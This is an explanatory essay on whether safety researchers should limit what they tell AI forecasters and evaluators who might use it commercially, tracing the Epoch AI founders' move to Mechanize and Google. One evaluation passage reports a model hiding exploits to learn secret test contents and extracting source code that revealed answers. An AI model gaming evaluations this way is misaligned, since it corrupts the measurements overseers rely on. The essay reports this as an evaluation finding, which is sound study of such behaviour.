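# Sharing information with AI forecasters and evaluators who may use it commercially

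## What forecasters and evaluators are told, and why it is worth money

People who work on AI safety share a lot of what they know with outside researchers who forecast AI development or test AI systems. Much of the same knowledge would help someone build AI products or invest in them. Should people who work on AI safety tell an outside researcher less because that researcher may profit from the information in a way that accelerates AI? Acceleration means that a given AI capability arrives earlier than it otherwise would. The question became an open dispute in April 2025, when three researchers left the forecasting group Epoch AI to found a start-up called Mechanize. Its core business is making simulated workplaces for training AI agents, according to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*.

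### What forecasters and evaluators do

A forecaster, here, is a person or group, such as Epoch AI, that estimates how AI capabilities, costs and effects will develop. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarised Epoch's recent output: an estimate that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run about 30 to 170 million agents at once on frontier models, a finding that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 47% per quarter for three years, and a new benchmark of whether AI can automate AI research. Some of this work needs little help from insiders because trade data and prices are public. Research on how developers train their models depends more on insiders. For example, Barber and Denain relied on 18 people at start-ups and AI laboratories, who talked or wrote to them, to describe for Epoch how developers make and buy training tasks, because this trade is mostly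 hidden from the public.

An evaluator is a person or group outside a developer that tests AI systems or examines the developer's safety claims. The non-profit METR does both. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received access to the final model, a version it calls "railfree", and the raw chain of thought (the working text that a model writes before it answers). It also received a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding software and answers to a questionnaire about risk. OpenAI told METR about incidents inside the company and shared other benchmark scores. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task in human working time that a model completes in half of its attempts. It got about 11 hours if it counted the model's cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR trusted neither figure, so it relied on the long-term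 trend in AI capabilities and the scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

Evaluators can do some work without developers' help. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists three evaluations done with no company involvement, all on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. Anyone can download the weights of these models. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it accepts free access and tokens from developers. Forecasting and evaluation also overlap, since Epoch makes forecasts and builds benchmarks, and forecasters rely heavily on METR's time horizons.

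### Kinds of information

People at AI developers and safety organisations supply the information. Safety organisations are bodies whose stated purpose is to reduce risks from AI, including funders and the safety teams inside developers. The information they supply ranges from harmless to closely guarded.

Published results, such as benchmark scores and cost trends, give no reader an edge over another, but they can still draw money into the field.

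A task set is a collection of problems, each with a grader, which is the program or rubric that scores an AI system's attempt. Some or all of the problems may form a holdout set, which evaluators keep from the developer so that a score cannot reflect training on those problems.

Elicitation means the prompts, tools and set-up used to get the best performance out of a model. It is hard to separate from the results, because a score means little to a reader who does not know how the evaluator got it. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Paul Christiano, who had incubated the team that became METR, wanted evaluators to share details of agent design that they could not easily separate from the results. He granted that such details might include small improvements on the state of the art. The team was more cautious at the time, and its account of testing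 GPT-4 and Claude that year left out the transcripts and the details of the agents.

Unpublished results are worth more to an outsider than published ones because few people have them. METR has six levels of confidentiality, and it puts the capabilities of unreleased models, the timing of evaluations and even the developer's name at the most restricted end (METR, 2026). Staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename.

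Developers also share confidential data with evaluators. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic supplied internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees (METR, 2025). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) extended this sort of inquiry to four developers and the agents they run internally. A person familiar with such dealings told Reuters that the information that bears on safety overlaps with the information that bears on profit, and that this leads to arguments and redactions (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, carried by The Indian Express).

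The remaining kind of information is informal research judgement, such as a view on which training method will work next, what is holding current agents back, or which developer is ahead. Because nobody writes these views down, they aren't marked confidential, but they may reveal confidential facts. For example, METR asks its staff not to say that no laboratory is close to doing some task, since a listener who knows what METR has tested could learn something from the remark.

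### Channels

Anyone can read published information, and the publisher can't control what readers do with it. In a private conversation, a researcher tells one person, usually with only an informal understanding about what that person may repeat. Barber and Denain's interviews worked this way, and researchers share most of what they tell each other at conferences or over lunch on the same terms.

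METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on non-public information.

Employment gives the fullest access, because a colleague hears things that nobody would think to put in a document. An embedded evaluator, meaning an outside evaluator with continuing access inside a developer, comes close and can have many informal conversations with staff. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture, according to the Reuters report in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic also encouraged its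 employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks, if UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which retells a TechCrunch story, is right.

Knowledge can also reach a company when it hires someone from an evaluator. A person who has designed tests there for three years keeps that skill after resigning, even if they take no files.

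### How a test becomes training material

A task with a grader has the most direct commercial use of anything on the list, as a coding task shows. Barber and Denain describe the common form as a snapshot of a software project that contains a bug, with an instruction to fix the bug.

When the task is used as a test, the evaluator places the model in a sealed copy of the project, with an operating system and the usual programmer's tools. The model reads files, edits code and runs commands until it ends the attempt. The grader then runs the tests that failed before the fix and should now pass, along with those that passed before and should still pass. The attempt scores 1 if all of them pass and 0 otherwise. If 3 of 64 attempts succeed, the evaluator reports a success rate of 3/64, or about 4.7%, and the model is unchanged.

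Now a developer takes the same project, the same instruction and the same grader, and again runs 64 attempts, of which 3 succeed. This time the scores go to a training program. The task has become an RL environment: a simulated setting with a grader, used to train a model by reinforcement learning, which means rewarding successful attempts. A widely used method, GRPO, compares the attempts with one another. In its simplest form the program subtracts the group's average from each score:

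- each successful attempt gets 1 − 0.047 = +0.953
- each failed attempt gets 0 − 0.047 = −0.047

The program then adjusts the model's weights so that the steps in the 3 successful attempts become more likely and the steps in the other 61 become slightly less likely. (The full method also divides by the spread of the scores.) Repeated over many tasks, this makes the model better at fixing bugs.

The task did not have to change. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2025), Will Brown of Prime Intellect, a company that hosts RL environments, presented evaluation, reinforcement learning and the production of synthetic training data as uses of the same object. Producing synthetic data requires only a good solution to imitate, so a developer could collect the 3 successful attempts and train on them directly.

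A developer can gain only so much from any particular test. If all 64 attempts fail, or all 64 succeed, every score equals the average and the program learns nothing. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 to 3%, and one suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. So a very hard test, which is often what an evaluator worried about dangerous capabilities wants, is useless for reinforcement learning today but may become useful once models improve. Training also requires many tasks of graded difficulty. A leaked set of a few dozen would probably hurt the evaluator more than it helped the developer, because the evaluator's scores would no longer mean much.

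Interviewees told Barber and Denain that their main demand of an RL environment is that a model cannot cheat its way to a high score. In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in intermediate submissions to find out what a task's secret tests contained, and in another task it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer. Such tricks spoil the measurement in an evaluation, and if they earn a reward during training, the model learns to cheat. An evaluator who has spent months finding and closing these holes has therefore learned much of what a seller of RL environments needs to know. One interviewee said the people best at making environments are probably those who create benchmarks "that actually get used".

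### Who would pay for what

Forecasters and evaluators use information commercially when they draw on it to found or advise a company, sell a product, invest, trade or take a job at an AI developer. Some kinds of information are more useful for these purposes than others.

| Commercial use | Information that serves it best | What the user gains |
|---|---|---|
| Founding a company that sells RL environments | Task sets with graders, and experience of how models cheat | Tasks to copy or extend, and the skill to make sound ones |
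| Selling an agent built on another company's model | Elicitation methods | Better performance from the same model |
| Advising a company, or taking a job at a developer | Informal research judgement; a rival's confidential data | A shorter list of things to try |
| Investing, trading shares or betting on prediction markets | Unpublished results; confidential data on progress and release dates | Knowledge ahead of the market |

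Interviewees mostly quoted Barber and Denain prices of $200 to $2,000 for making a task, and two founders said that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. Anthropic alone had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion in this market in a year. Published results can never be exclusive, so they rarely make anyone rich. They have their effect by reaching many people. Christiano accepted that people who had underestimated AI might invest more once accurate results corrected them.

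The most profitable uses of information are not always the ones that most accelerate AI development. Someone who buys shares on early news of a strong test result may make a lot of money without making any AI capability arrive sooner. Selling good training tasks may earn less, but it improves a model directly. Buying the shares does, however, give the forecaster a conflict of interest, which is a financial or personal stake that could bias a recipient's judgement or use of information.

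### Disclosure and use

Disclosing information means passing it on, while using it means acting on it. A forecaster who publishes a developer's internal score has disclosed it, even if he earns nothing from doing so. A former evaluator who remembers how models cheated and builds better graders as a result has used what she learned, possibly without telling anyone.

Most existing safeguards deal with disclosure. METR, for example, uses codenames, restricted channels and staff training mainly to prevent leaks. Its list of easy mistakes also includes forecasting on public prediction markets about matters on which staff may have inside knowledge. METR reasonably treats this as a confidentiality problem, because a confident public forecast reveals something about what the forecaster knows. But a forecaster who bets money is also using the information for financial gain, whether or not anyone notices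 the bet.

According to the Reuters report in The Indian Express, AI developers fear that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. The measures under discussion include having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. An employee can see what an evaluator copies, but not how the evaluator uses remembered information two years later. Controlling that later use calls for a use restriction, which is an agreed limit on what a recipient may do with information, or a cooling-off period, which is a set time after leaving a role during which certain jobs or dealings are off limits.

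Using confidential information is also harder to prove than leaking it. An investigator can often trace a leaked document to its source, but a company's product draws on what its founders know, most of which comes from public papers and their own work. To show that a particular piece of confidential information sped up AI, a critic would have to establish what would have happened without it, which the founders themselves may not know.

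## From Epoch AI to Mechanize: what happened and what is known

### Epoch's purpose and its funders

Seven researchers, including Jaime Sevilla, who became its director, and Tamay Besiroglu, started Epoch AI in 2022. They wanted to work out when and how developers would build transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on society as large as the industrial revolution's. They hoped that grantmakers, policymakers and technical researchers would use the answers. Their work included collecting data on past trends, such as the computing power used to train more than 100 AI models, and building quantitative models to forecast from those trends. Epoch released the data on computing power for anyone to use.

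Epoch had close ties to people who worry about AI risk. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that pays for much of the research on that risk, funded Epoch and worked with it, and Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy advised it. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with its own AI governance team, was Epoch's fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives donations for a group that is not yet a charity. Epoch also raised money and advertised jobs within the effective altruism movement, whose members give heavily to work on AI risk. In February 2023 it was seeking enough money to run until September 2025.

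But Epoch's founders promised to inform decisions about AI, not to slow AI down. Epoch was a forecaster with safety-minded funders, not quite a safety organisation, and much of the later quarrel came from people who had assumed it was one.

Epoch did withhold some things in its early days. Staff announced papers and posts internally before publishing so that colleagues could object. When asked how often this had mattered, one team member recalled three long conversations about particular pieces, none of which changed much. The same person recalled at least three cases in which Epoch had dropped a project or cut information from an article to avoid drawing attention to a topic, but also thought that people in AI safety had become too reluctant to discuss such matters openly.

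### The departure in April 2025

Besiroglu left in April 2025 with two colleagues, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil. Their new company, Mechanize, announced that it would build virtual work environments, benchmarks and training data for automating the whole economy. Besides computer use, the environments would include long tasks with no clear criterion of success, coordination with other people, and changes of plan after an interruption. Besiroglu wrote on X that the goal was "the full automation of all work", according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mechanize Aims for ‘Automation of All Work’*. The founders were betting that most of AI's value would come from ordinary jobs rather than from a small number of superhuman researchers running in a data centre.

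Besiroglu told The New York Times that he wanted a fully automated economy "as fast as possible", according to *AI Startup Mechanize Aims To Replace All Professional Roles*. The founders thought that full automation might still take 10 to 30 years. Mechanize was therefore openly trying to accelerate AI, but that doesn't establish whether it has succeeded.

*A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reported that after the launch, people ridiculed Besiroglu for his plan to replace all human workers. People who worry about AI risk objected more specifically that researchers whose work safety-minded donors had supported were now going to speed AI up. Some added that this would damage the trust that information-sharing depends on. Epoch reposted the announcement and wished the founders luck, which at least one critic took as a tacit endorsement.

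The founders' opinions should not have surprised anyone who had followed them. All three had expressed doubts about the standard arguments for AI risk, and Barnett had been especially open about his. But as far as the public record shows, they had not announced a plan to start a company.

### Sevilla's replies

Sevilla stayed at Epoch. A rumour that he would join Mechanize went round during the first online discussions, and he denied it.

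One commenter had taken Sevilla's opinions as a description of Epoch's culture. Sevilla replied that his views differed from those of his employees and of the organisation, and that Epoch had a range of views, which he thought it needed to figure out what would happen. He wrote that he had helped start Epoch to get more evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. He said he had tried to be transparent about this, but had changed his mind often and found it time-consuming to explain every change.

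He also argued that people who disagreed with him could still use Epoch's work. He cited *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, two widely read forecasts of very fast AI progress. Both rely heavily on Epoch's research, and he disagrees with both.

Sevilla was blunter in his posts on X, where he said he supported faster AI development on balance, so that people could benefit earlier. He was not very concerned about a violent takeover by AI, but he worried about concentration of power and about gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI systems take over more of what they do. He wrote that he "selfishly" wanted himself, his friends and his family to benefit, and that for some of his older relatives it might matter a lot whether explosive growth arrived in 10 years or 20.

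These replies answer the charge that Epoch as a body had adopted Mechanize's aims, but they don't settle whether Epoch's donors knew what they were paying for. The posts critics cited dated from 2025. In January of that year, around the time the public learned that OpenAI had funded Epoch's mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, Sevilla had called slowing AI development a mistake. A donor who gave in early 2023 could not have read any of this. One commenter therefore asked whether an organisation whose outlook changes this much should offer to return unspent money, though he stressed that he did not know what Epoch had told its donors. He also saw a good argument against returning it, since the donors had paid for forecasts and received them.

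### What Mechanize sells

Mechanize sells RL environments to AI labs and does not train models. It started with software engineering because a program can grade code. A typical task asks an agent to build a feature, deploy an application or debug an unfamiliar codebase. The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up* cites a RuntimeWire report that one engineer takes each task from idea to finished grader in about a week, with most of the effort going into making the grader fair, consistent and hard to cheat.

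Mechanize also publishes evaluations. In May 2026 it released GBA Eval, which gives a coding agent 24 hours to write an emulator of the Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console, from scratch. According to *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026), an account of the company by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, Mechanize argued that existing public tests sometimes overstate and sometimes understate how well models can code. That may well be true, but a company that sells training for a skill and also publishes a test of it has a conflict of interest, because a test that exposes a weakness in current models also promotes the company's training.

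Mechanize announced in April 2026 that it had raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million. If that valuation includes the new money, the investors bought less than 2% of the company. Its backers include Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026). 智东西 also lists Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist until the summer of 2026, may also be a backer, but the evidence is weak. It comes from *AI Startup Mechanize Aims To Replace All Professional Roles*, which credits The New York Times but gets the year of Mechanize's founding wrong. If Dean did invest, a senior Google scientist had a stake in a company that Google later negotiated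 with.

In the argument over the launch, an investor also commented, disclosed their investment, and wrote that the founders had engaged with the arguments about AI risk more than most people had.

### The deal with Google

On 5 August 2026 Business Insider, citing four people familiar with the talks, reported that Google was in talks with Mechanize over a deal worth more than $1.5 billion. Both companies declined to comment. SiliconANGLE, The Next Web and 智东西 based their stories on Business Insider's report, so they do not independently confirm it.

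Under the terms in that report, Google would hire some of Mechanize's staff to help evaluate and develop Google's models, and would take a non-exclusive licence to Mechanize's technology. Mechanize would remain a company and keep ownership of its technology. The Next Web points out that the reported sum covers the whole arrangement, so Google might divide it among licence fees, salaries, founders and investors. The sum is three times the April valuation, but it is not a price for the company.

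The talks seem to have led to a deal within weeks, though the press learned of it later. On 25 August, Gonzales (2026), in *Google’s $1.5 Billion AI Coding Play Could Escalate Its Fight With OpenAI*, still described a deal that Google "may be considering". But Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile lists August as the month he joined Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, according to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026). That article is a Chinese summary of a further Business Insider report, dated 12 September, that Google had completed the deal. More than ten Mechanize engineers reportedly moved as well. Benzinga's *Google Boosts AI Coding Armory by Completing Mechanize AI Talent Deal* (2026), published the same day, also placed Besiroglu, Mechanize's former chief executive, at DeepMind.

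Guive Assadi now runs Mechanize, which expects to continue its other business. IT之家 writes that the company has lost its founding team but names only Besiroglu among the founders who moved, so it is unclear where Barnett and Erdil went.

The final price is also unknown. IT之家 says the financial terms are now public but gives only the figure from the August talks. It also does not confirm that Google signed the licence on the terms reported in August, although it describes such deals as a way to get both people and technology. The evidence for the licence therefore comes from the earlier reports, while Besiroglu's move is better supported because it appears on his own profile.

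As reported, the deal gives Google a non-exclusive licence, so it is wrong to call it an acquisition, as several people have. IT之家 uses a Chinese term for "talent acquisition" in its headline, and The Next Web mentions that Deedy Das, a commentator on X, called the talks an acquisition. Mechanize may still sell the same environments to other laboratories, which Google could have prevented if it had bought the company. Google has used this structure before, including in 2025 for the coding start-up Windsurf, and it avoids much of the antitrust scrutiny that a purchase would attract.

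The deal makes the case a fuller example of commercial use than it was in 2025. About 16 months after leaving Epoch, Besiroglu had founded a company, sold training material to AI developers and taken a job at one of them. Google appears to have wanted the people as much as the product. The Next Web says it was paying for the judgement to find where coding models fail and to build fair tests around those failures. Besiroglu presumably developed some of that judgement at Epoch, and IT之家 mentions his time there as relevant experience, but this is not evidence that he misused anything.

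### What is documented and what is alleged

The most serious allegation is that the founders took safety funding and then used the results to do the opposite of what the funders wanted. A prominent effective altruist called Barnett a "sellout and traitor" on X. Another critic tried to state the charge more carefully, writing that Barnett was "allegedly" using results from his funded work, and admitted that he did not know which results Mechanize was using. He first wrote that the funders wanted to slow AI down, then corrected this to say that they wanted to understand trends in AI capabilities in order to make AI safer.

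Barnett denied the charge, saying that he had never redirected money meant for slowing AI, that Mechanize was a new company with separate funding, and that no philanthropic donation from his earlier work supported it. The list of private investors fits this account. He added that the founders "do not plan on meaningfully making use" of benchmarks, datasets or tools from his previous jobs. When a critic objected that "meaningfully" left room for interpretation, Barnett replied that people were treating an accusation as credible without any evidence.

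Both of them had a point. The accusers had produced no file, task or conversation that Mechanize had used, and Barnett did not have to disprove a claim that nobody had made specific. But his denial covered only the founders' plans at the time and things that can be copied, not what the founders had learned about how models fail or what people had told them in confidence while they worked at Epoch. Besiroglu and Erdil do not appear to have made a comparable statement.

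The suspicion about Epoch's benchmarks is weaker than the suspicion about know-how. It began largely with one critic wondering whether Mechanize would have to pay Epoch to use them. There is no public evidence that Mechanize used them. FrontierMath, the most famous thing Epoch had built, consists of mathematics problems, so it would probably have been of little direct use to Mechanize, which began with software engineering.

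Critics have not identified a broken promise either. Barnett said that, as far as he knew, the grant that supported him had no condition about slowing AI, and neither Epoch nor Open Philanthropy appears to have accused the founders of breaching an agreement. Some critics thought an obligation could exist without a written condition. One pointed to the rules that bar government officials from certain jobs for a time after leaving office, partly to prevent the appearance of impropriety. He accepted that the AI safety community had no such binding rule, and said he would probably acquit Barnett. Besiroglu's position is a little different because he co-founded Epoch and so shared responsibility for how it presented itself to donors.

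Laboratories buy RL environments privately, and Mechanize keeps its customers' names secret, so outsiders cannot compare its tasks with Epoch's unpublished work. The lack of evidence that information passed from Epoch to Mechanize is therefore a good reason not to call the founders guilty, but only weak evidence that none did. The founders' contracts with Epoch would at least show whether they owed it confidentiality or a cooling-off period, but no one seems to have published them.

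## The case for sharing less

Soon after Mechanize launched, Chris Leong, a regular writer on AI safety forums, argued in a short post that forecasting and evaluation groups should take more care over whom they hire. He called the founders' move a "massive burning of the commons". The commons here is the trust that lets insiders talk openly. Every forecaster benefits from it, and a few people can damage it for the rest.

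Step by step, the argument goes like this:

1. Forecasting and evaluation groups do better work when they hire people with varied views, because this counters bias.
2. They also do better work when other people can speak to them freely.
3. Both practices are safe only if the staff who worry less about AI risk do not use what they learn to profit from speeding up AI.
4. When some of them do, people trust such groups less and become more guarded, even with staff who have done nothing of the kind.
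5. Organisations should therefore hire more selectively, and funders have a weaker reason to support a group whose staff may leave to speed up AI.

Leong regarded guardedness as the damage and hoped that better hiring would prevent it; he did not advise anyone to tell forecasters less. But a researcher who accepts the first four steps and is meeting a forecaster next week can't wait for better hiring. Telling him something is worthwhile only if the benefit, b, is greater than p × h, where p is the chance that he uses it to speed up AI and h is the harm if he does. If she raises her estimate of p from 1% to 5% because of the news about Mechanize, the benefit has to be five times as large as before to justify telling him. She needs to make this comparison only for things that he cannot already read.

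It is plausible that one such departure makes people guarded with everyone, but there is little evidence for it. Leong gave no example of anyone who had stopped talking to forecasters. One forum writer, who had believed that Epoch existed to reduce AI risk, wrote that it was now hard to trust people in AI safety generally. But that writer had several other grievances, mostly about OpenAI and Anthropic. The writer also felt bad about criticising Epoch, because its staff had been unusually open about their motives, and guessed that for every group that open, at least three only pretended to care about the risk. This suggests a problem with Leong's argument, which is that if people share less with forecasters who admit to being optimistic about AI, optimists will learn to keep quiet about their views.

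### Did the founders misuse anything?

Leong worried that people could not speak freely to forecasters who might misuse what they heard. A commenter asked him what the misuse had been, and distinguished two rules he might have in mind. One is narrow, like a doctor's duty not to reveal a patient's records. The other is very broad and forbids ever using information against the interests of someone who shared it while cooperating with you.

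The commenter thought Leong's post sounded like the broad rule, which would be hard to follow and enforce, and bad for AI safety. Some people have left OpenAI because they feared it was being careless, and have used what they learned there to warn the public, presumably against OpenAI's wishes. A duty never to use information against the interests of whoever supplied it would apply to them as much as to the founders of Mechanize.

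Leong replied that the founders were, in his view, "recklessly accelerating AI", and that it mattered how bad and how rare such acts were. The commenter answered that if acceleration was the real complaint, Leong should have said so at the start instead of talking about trust. Rules designed to protect trust might do little to prevent acceleration, as the OpenAI case suggests.

The founders do not accept that acceleration is bad. When Mechanize turned to automating software engineering, Leong called this even harder to defend than its original plan. Barnett replied that a software singularity, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster, was unlikely. He added that even if he expected one, he would not think the work harmful on balance, because faster AI would bring medical and economic benefits to people alive today. Leong compared this to picking up pennies in front of a steamroller,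 and asked why Barnett did not at least wait to see whether progress stalled. So the charge of misuse will persuade only people who already agree with Leong about acceleration.

The commenter is right to object to the word "misuse". Nobody has shown that the founders broke a duty they had accepted, and a duty broad enough to forbid what they did would also forbid whistleblowing. A ban on using the information for private profit would still allow most whistleblowing, but recipients would have to agree to it beforehand, as doctors and lawyers do with their professional duties.

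Passing information on raises a similar difficulty. One proposal in these circles was that researchers should not repeat anything other researchers consider dangerous, even if they disagree, unless they also learned it from another source. A critic pointed out that if Alice told him about her research, Bob could stop him from discussing it, even though Bob was not involved and some people consider nearly everything dangerous. The critic did accept a duty to keep quiet when the person who told him had asked him to.

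But a person can become more careful without accusing anyone of breaking a duty. Leong himself said it is a mistake to hire people who will act strongly against your interests, even if they break no ethical rule. The commenter compared this with Coca-Cola losing an employee to Pepsi, which should not normally make Coca-Cola rethink its hiring. The comparison is fair if only sales are at stake, but Leong thinks faster AI could contribute to a catastrophe. If he is right, even a small chance of helping to cause it justifies some precaution.

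### Telling certain people less

The discussion under Leong's post mixed four remedies: sharing less with certain people, screening new staff, avoiding projects that help AI developers, and giving forecasting groups less funding. Each remedy would require a different person to act, and an objection to one often doesn't apply to the others.

Telling someone less is the easiest option, because a researcher can do it alone and immediately, and can reverse it later. Deciding whom to tell less is hard. Most people would go by the forecaster's stated opinions, which would have worked for Mechanize, since all three founders had publicly expressed doubts about AI risk.

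A researcher who judged by opinions alone would have wrongly treated Sevilla like the founders. He also supports faster AI development, but he stayed at Epoch and says he has turned down opportunities to join major AI laboratories because he thinks his present work does more good. It seems better to decide what to share based mainly on the kind of information, and to withhold a valuable training idea from nearly everyone outside the project. This requires less guessing about character and gives optimists no reason to hide their views.

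### Screening new staff

Leong himself proposed more careful hiring. An Epoch employee called the attitude behind his post a recipe for an intellectual bubble, and said people will naturally use what they learn for whatever purposes they think best. Leong replied that he didn't want to ignore forecasts because of the forecaster's views. He wrote that everyone should listen to the best forecasters, but that a funder worried about AI risk doesn't have to pay for them.

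Yarrow Bouchard, another commenter on Leong's post, thought Epoch had only two choices. It could accept that its staff would disagree about which actions are ethical, including whether to found an AI company. Or it could hire only people who expect advanced AI soon and think it very dangerous, and get forecasts that repeat what those people already believed. Leong denied wanting to hire only people who expect advanced AI soon.

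David Mathers argued that a group could screen the people it hires and still get real disagreement about timing and the size of the risk. It could hire people who expect advanced AI to take decades but still think it very dangerous, people with no firm view on timing, and people like him, who thought the risk of extinction was low but opposed increasing it even if it was only 1 in 1,000. Mathers also defended the people who wanted screening. He said they had watched project after project begin with talk of reducing risk and end up advancing AI capabilities, and they did not have to be dogmatists to worry that it would happen again.

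This only partly answers Bouchard. Mathers' candidates disagree about a lot, but they agree that speeding up AI is bad, and a group that hires only them excludes anyone who might argue that it is good. That matters less for a forecast of chip production than for an estimate of whether AI will benefit people, where much of what a reader wants is disagreement about the risks.

One commenter thought that, when screening people, a strong attraction to money and a lack of self-awareness were better warning signs than any philosophical view about AI. Leong agreed that "value alignment" was too simple a test. Another commenter worried that optimists can easily find well-paid opportunities that depend on their staying optimistic. Pessimists have fewer such opportunities, so even honest forecasters may feel more pressure toward optimism.

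The simplest suggestion was to ask applicants what they intend to do. If someone says he may use what he learns to start an AI company and won't feel bad about it, nobody has to hire him. The objection that screening destroys diversity holds for tests of beliefs about AI, but it is much weaker here because the question excludes people for their plans. An applicant can still lie, or change his mind after three years in the job, but Leong agreed that trying to be certain about anyone would be a mistake because the side effects would be too great.

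### Avoiding projects that help developers

One commenter thought Epoch's mistake was its choice of projects. In the commenter's view, Epoch should have avoided work likely to do more harm than good, such as evaluations of how well AI systems use computers, and should not have given Besiroglu enough authority to start such work. The commenter did not know whether he had started any. Someone else pointed out that Besiroglu had been associate director since Epoch was first announced, so nobody there had promoted him by mistake.

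Leong doubted that an organisation could hire competent people and then permanently bar them from leading. It would have to promote less able colleagues over them and either explain why or refuse to discuss it. The reply was that organisations do this all the time. LeBron James's skill at basketball doesn't entitle him to run the league, and someone who carries out projects brilliantly may still choose them badly.

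An organisation can avoid Leong's difficulty by deciding which projects are too risky before it decides who will lead them. This is the only one of the four remedies that doesn't depend on predicting what people will do later. If Epoch never builds a computer-use test, nobody can use it as a training environment, and no employee learns how to make a good one by building it. But to predict when AI will do office work, forecasters need to know how well it uses a computer. Without such tests, Epoch will forecast automation less well, and developers will still build their own. So the remedy makes most sense for tests that would help developers a lot without improving forecasts much.

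### The donors' complaint

Some critics were more concerned about how donors' money was used than about secrets. One commenter put Open Philanthropy's support for Epoch at $9 million. These critics argued that donations meant to make AI safer should not end up paying to train the founders of a company that speeds up AI development.

Barnett thought it absurd to have to follow his former funders' views forever. A critic replied that the duty need not last forever, and gave the example of a young lawyer who takes a competitive job with an environmental group. For several years the group pays for her training and she benefits from its reputation, then she leaves directly for a much better-paid job at a timber company. The critic would call her something of a traitor, even if no contract forbade the move.

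Many people would share that reaction, but an environmental group openly takes one side of a dispute, and the lawyer knew which side when she joined. Epoch had taken no such side, and Leong himself described the funders' aim as understanding AI capabilities without accidentally advancing them. If that was their aim, a funder can fairly be disappointed with what happened, but it is harder to say that an employee who had always been open about his doubts changed sides. Another commenter observed that a funder worried about Barnett's views could have asked for some assurance before paying.

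The commenter who asked whether Epoch should offer to return unspent money compared Epoch to a progressive campaign group that becomes moderate. He said such a group should not keep spending progressives' donations on its new position, but granted that any change at Epoch was less pronounced.

Another commenter asked whether 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity that has shifted its focus to AI, owes refunds to people who gave when it covered more causes. A refund rule would need to state in advance what sort of change counts, and apparently no one in the discussion proposed a wording. Funders could instead make shorter grants, so that less money is left over when a group changes its mind. But short grants make it hard for a group to plan, and give funders even more power over what it says.

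A refund or a shorter grant would not have stopped Mechanize, because it raised its money from private investors. Its founders left with skills that Epoch could not have refunded. The donors' complaint is therefore a better reason for funders to ask questions before they give than for them to demand their money back. Leong's warning that Epoch would find it harder to raise money is also reasonable, but funders should weigh the possible harm from former staff against the value of the forecasts, which remain useful whatever their authors do next.

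### Research groups that kept their work private

Some AI safety groups were already guarding much more than what they said to a few people, because they worried about information hazards. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defined these as risks from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

In November 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of smarter-than-human AI, adopted a policy it called "nondisclosed-by-default". Nate Soares (2018) explained in *2018 Update* that most results would stay inside MIRI unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction to the dangers of open research that its reporters had seen.

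MIRI was studying alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, and Soares did not know whether its ideas would also make AI more powerful. They might be like interval arithmetic, which calculates an upper and a lower bound for each result to show how large the error can be, but doesn't make a computer any faster. In his view, MIRI should then publish them as widely as possible. But they might instead be like probability theory, which can't sort pictures of cats by itself but was central to the discovery of machine learning. In that case, publishing them might speed up AI, and it could take many years to find out.

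Soares also thought that confidentiality helped MIRI's researchers think. They had been avoiding ideas whose dangers they hadn't yet thought through, but reported thinking more freely in closed rooms and at retreats, on the understanding that nothing they said would be shared outside. These reports are weak evidence because they are the researchers' own impressions, but they suggest that strict limits on what leaves a group can make conversation inside it more open.

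Soares expected the policy to hurt MIRI significantly by making it harder to recruit, get comments from outsiders, help other researchers and raise money. He thought MIRI would probably face most of these difficulties in full.

MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported less concrete progress on the research than expected, and MIRI scaled the work back. Its 2024 strategy update repeated Soares's assessment that the effort had "largely failed". MIRI now focuses mainly on public communication and policy, and argues for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

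At least one of the drawbacks Soares predicted did occur. When MIRI asked for donations in 2025, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that outsiders could not judge a group that withheld most of its work. A MIRI employee replied that fear of speeding up AI was a smaller reason for MIRI's reticence than people supposed, and that MIRI mainly wanted donors who would let it try unusual things without justifying each one. The employee also said that an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet even though it had produced essentially nothing.

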